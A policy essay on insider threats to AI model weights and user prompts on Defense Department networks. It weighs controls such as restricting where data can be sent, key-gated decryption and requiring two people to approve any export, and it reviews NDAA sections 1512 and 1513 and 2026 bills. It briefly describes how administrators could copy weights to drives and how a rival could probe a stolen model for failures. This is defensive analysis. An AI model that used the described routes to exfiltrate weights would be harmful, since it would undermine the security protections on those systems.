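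A destination control lets the servers send data only to a short list of approved machines. The Department of Defense's Zero Trust programme provides part of this by requiring components to keep an inventory of approved devices and refuse network access to any other, so an administrator could not simply plug in a private laptop. They could still copy the weights to an approved machine and from there to a portable drive, unless the host has disabled the ports or made someone else responsible for writing to drives. At the NSA, data transfer agents do that job, but the roles are no longer separate if an administrator is also an agent.

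To control decryption, the host encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate device, which releases the key only to a server that passes a check. A storage administrator who copied the encrypted file would be unable to use it, but the people who run the server could still copy the decrypted weights unless the server's chips also encrypt their memory.

The Zero Trust list may not automatically apply these controls to a model. Its data work starts with an inventory, in which data owners identify what they hold and review the risk of loss or unauthorised access. A component may not count a weights file as its own data, particularly if the cloud provider stores it under a private agreement with the developer. Nobody in the department would then be responsible for assessing the risk that someone copies the file.

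### Reading prompts and stealing weights are different harms

An application administrator who browses analysts' saved chats is doing something very close to what Teixeira did. The chats are text, which the administrator can understand and carry away in small amounts. They may reveal more than the reports Teixeira searched for, because an analyst's questions show what the military is worried about or planning, and the analyst may have attached the reports as well.

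Volume limits do almost nothing to protect prompts and outputs. A 20-page report is roughly 60,000 bytes of plain text, which would pass through the 10-megabit-per-second limit in a twentieth of a second. An administrator could also write down the important paragraph. Protecting prompts and outputs depends on the same measures as protecting reports on JWICS: need-to-know restrictions, encryption with separate keys, and a record of who opened what.

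Someone could copy a model's weights without reading anything, even if they had never opened an intelligence report and had no interest in one. Teixeira's methods would not work for this. At one character per byte and 3,000 characters a page, a printout of the one-terabyte file would run to more than 300 million pages, so controls on printers, notebooks and phone cameras would not prevent the theft.

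The damage is different too. The developer loses a trade secret, and a rival government may gain a capability it could not build. That government could also test the model privately and without limit to find inputs that make it fail or give bad advice. This would hurt an American command that relied on the model, even if the model file contained no classified information. The theft does none of this harm if the developer has already published the same weights.

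Colleagues are also less likely to notice an administrator stealing a model than a technician reading intelligence. People at Otis saw intelligence on a technician's screen and knew something was odd. When an administrator copies a model, the screen shows a progress bar that looks the same whether the copy is going to a replacement server or an unauthorized drive.

The two harms overlap if engineers trained the model on classified documents, because a thief might extract some of the text from the model without ever opening the documents on the network.

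### Does anyone need to know a weights file?

Need to know is a test for information that a person understands. A supervisor can ask whether an analyst's assignment requires a report on submarines, but it is hard to apply the same test to a model's weights, which are a trillion numbers that no one can read.

Taken literally, the need-to-know test means that no person should have a usable copy of a model's weights, because nobody needs to know what the file contains. This is a good rule, and it supports keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except on the servers that run them. But an administrator can also truthfully say that the job requires access to the file, and the test does not distinguish between moving the file to a new server and keeping a copy of it.

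The rule also may not apply, because it governs classified information and ordinary commercial weights may be unclassified. Security staff usually treat anything leaving a classified system as classified until someone has reviewed it. That practice would give them grounds to stop someone from carrying out a drive containing the weights, but it would not establish which administrators should have been able to copy them.

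The need-to-know test still applies to a model trained on classified documents, but it is too coarse. The weights mix material from all the documents, so no one can remove a single report for a reader who doesn't need to know it. Strictly, anyone with a copy would need to know everything the model was trained on. Ordinary users might face the same requirement if they could extract the text with careful questions.

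Permissions for particular actions would work better. A host could grant separate permissions to load the weights onto an approved server, replace them with a new version, decrypt them and export them. Hardly anyone needs to export the weights, so the host could require two people and a written reason for each export. PAM tools can enforce some of these rules if an engineer has defined the actions in advance.

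### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress dealt with the security of the department's AI systems in two sections of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The secretary also had to review the department's existing practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline.

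Section 1512 does not mention insiders, administrators or weights. The policy it requires has to address data leakage and "model extraction", but model extraction usually means reconstructing a model by sending it many queries, which an administrator with the file doesn't need to do. The section also calls for auditing and monitoring standards to protect AI systems against corruption and unauthorised manipulation. Copying a file doesn't corrupt or change it, so a monitoring system could meet that standard and still miss the theft.

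Section 1513 addresses this problem much more directly. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the secretary must develop a framework for the physical and digital security of AI that the department acquires, expressly including model weights. The framework must cover theft and insider threats. It must also lead to requirements for companies that develop, deploy, store or host the technology, including cloud providers that only store the weights. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

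The wording on insiders covers only risks "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense", which does not ordinarily include a cloud company's storage administrator. The department would have to cover that person through the provisions on theft and on contractors' security. It can do so because Congress told it to fit the requirements to the different tasks of storing, hosting and deploying a model. It could, for instance, require two people for any export of weights but not for routine work on the application.

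Congress also told the secretary to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow down AI. A provider could use that to argue against a control that delays repairs or makes a model run more slowly.

The framework has no deadline, and neither do the contract rules that would make companies follow it. The secretary only had to send Congress a status update within 180 days, and the framework is supposed to contain its own timetable. Until the contract rules change, section 1513 does not by itself require a cloud provider to do anything.

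The lawyer Matthew Ferraro noted in *CMMC for AI* that the requirements are also meant to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme. That programme checks how contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information on their own systems, so the department would have to adapt it considerably for a top-secret cloud. The Pentagon also halted the programme's next phase, probably in part because companies were struggling to meet the existing standards, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*.

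The most specific government advice on weights came before the act, in April 2024, when the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and partner agencies published guidance for owners of national security systems and defence contractors that run models someone else developed. The guidance recommended keeping weights in an isolated store or a dedicated hardware device, and having administrators work from separate, more secure computers. It is voluntary, but the department does not need to wait for new research before writing these controls into a contract.

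### Later bills

Members of Congress proposed more direct measures in 2026. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in June. The bill would add a clause to AI contracts requiring the developer or provider of a frontier model to report the theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. The same deadline would apply to attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive material through insiders, and to unauthorised changes to system prompts or safety filters, including those by an operator who quietly changed what every user of the model reads.

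In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks put forward the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), large AI contractors would have to tell the department who has access to their weights and certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate. This would be a real advance because the department would have a list of the people who could copy a model. The NSA had no reliable list of its own privileged users when Snowden left.

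The Banks and Gillibrand bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. It would probably cover the developers with the largest contracts, but it might not cover a cloud provider that hosts a model under a general computing contract or a subcontractor that staffs the data centre.

Representative Ronny Jackson proposed a less strict approach in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The secretary would publish guidance on insider threats for contractors that develop, maintain or operate the department's AI, but the amendment expressly leaves companies free to ignore it. The guidance would cover vetting, access controls and monitoring. It would also identify the roles that need more security, which could include the administrators of the machines that run a model.

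| Measure | Status | Insiders | Weights | Administrators | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Law | Not named | Not named | Not named | Policy due mid-June 2026; report due 31 August 2026 |
| Section 1513 | Law | The department's own workforce | Named | Not named, but covers companies that store or host models | No deadline for the framework |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Bill | Foreign attempts through insiders | Report theft within 72 hours | Not named | In new contracts from 30 days after enactment, in existing ones by 90 days |
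| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Bill | Main subject | Report who has access, and theft within 72 hours | Included if they have access to weights | Regulations within 180 days of enactment |
| Jackson amendment | Proposal | Main subject | Models in general | Contractors that maintain or operate AI | Voluntary guidance within 180 days of enactment |

Some of this may become law through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. Banks has described the reporting requirement as part of that legislation, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. The committee's summary of the bill doesn't list the requirement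 among the cyber and AI provisions, though a summary can omit smaller sections.

Banks's stated concern is Chinese nationals who work at American AI companies. That concern is reasonable for a developer's commercial offices, but ordinarily only American citizens can get the clearances needed to administer a classified system. Rules aimed mainly at foreign employees might not cover the administrators on the department's own networks.

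The committee's summary lists provisions that could bring in more administrators. The department would plan private data centres on military bases and study how to offer commercial software services on classified networks. It would also have to write security standards for AI agents, some of which may have privileged accounts.

Other proposals concern advanced AI more generally. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* reported that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly want the NSA to issue guidance against theft, sabotage and espionage. Under another proposed House amendment, officials would "prepare strategies to protect the weights of advanced artificial intelligence systems" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

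### Are isolation, clearances and prison enough?

There is a good case that the department doesn't need special controls for model weights on its classified networks. These networks have no open route to the internet, so an administrator can't upload a model to a foreign server and would have to carry it out of a guarded building on a drive. Everyone with access has passed a background check and can expect years in prison if caught taking a model.

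A classified network is also an odd place to steal a commercial model from, because the developer's own servers hold the same or very similar weights, and many of the people who maintain them have no clearance. A foreign intelligence service would probably try those servers first. On this view, extra controls on the military's copy would slow repairs without protecting the easier target.

That argument is fairly convincing for ordinary commercial weights. It is much weaker for a model customised for classified work, because the developer's commercial servers might not hold a copy. It does not apply to prompts and outputs, which exist only where people use the model.

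Isolation also depends on who controls portable drives. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and administrators have legitimate reasons to carry one, such as installing updates, moving backups and replacing failed disks. Manning and Snowden both got large numbers of files out of classified networks. GenAI.mil is less isolated, since it serves users on unclassified networks who can also reach the public internet.

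Snowden, Teixeira and Laatsch all had security clearances. They are a tiny fraction of the workforce, and background checks have no doubt kept out others who would have done the same. But a low rate of betrayal is less reassuring when one person can copy an entire model in 15 minutes, because prosecuting that person wouldn't get the weights back.

Criminal law covers the theft of a model less clearly than it covered what Teixeira did. The Espionage Act protects national defence information, which might not include a commercial model. Stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The main federal law on computer misuse may not help much. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by obtaining, for a bad reason, information they were entitled to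 obtain. An administrator whose job includes handling the weights might therefore not break that law by copying them.

Prosecutors could probably still find a charge to bring against an administrator who copied a model. But a penalty deters only people who think they will be caught, and an administrator may reasonably expect one more copy to look like maintenance. If someone else has to approve the drive or release the key, the administrator needs an accomplice, and finding one is harder than writing a convincing repair ticket.
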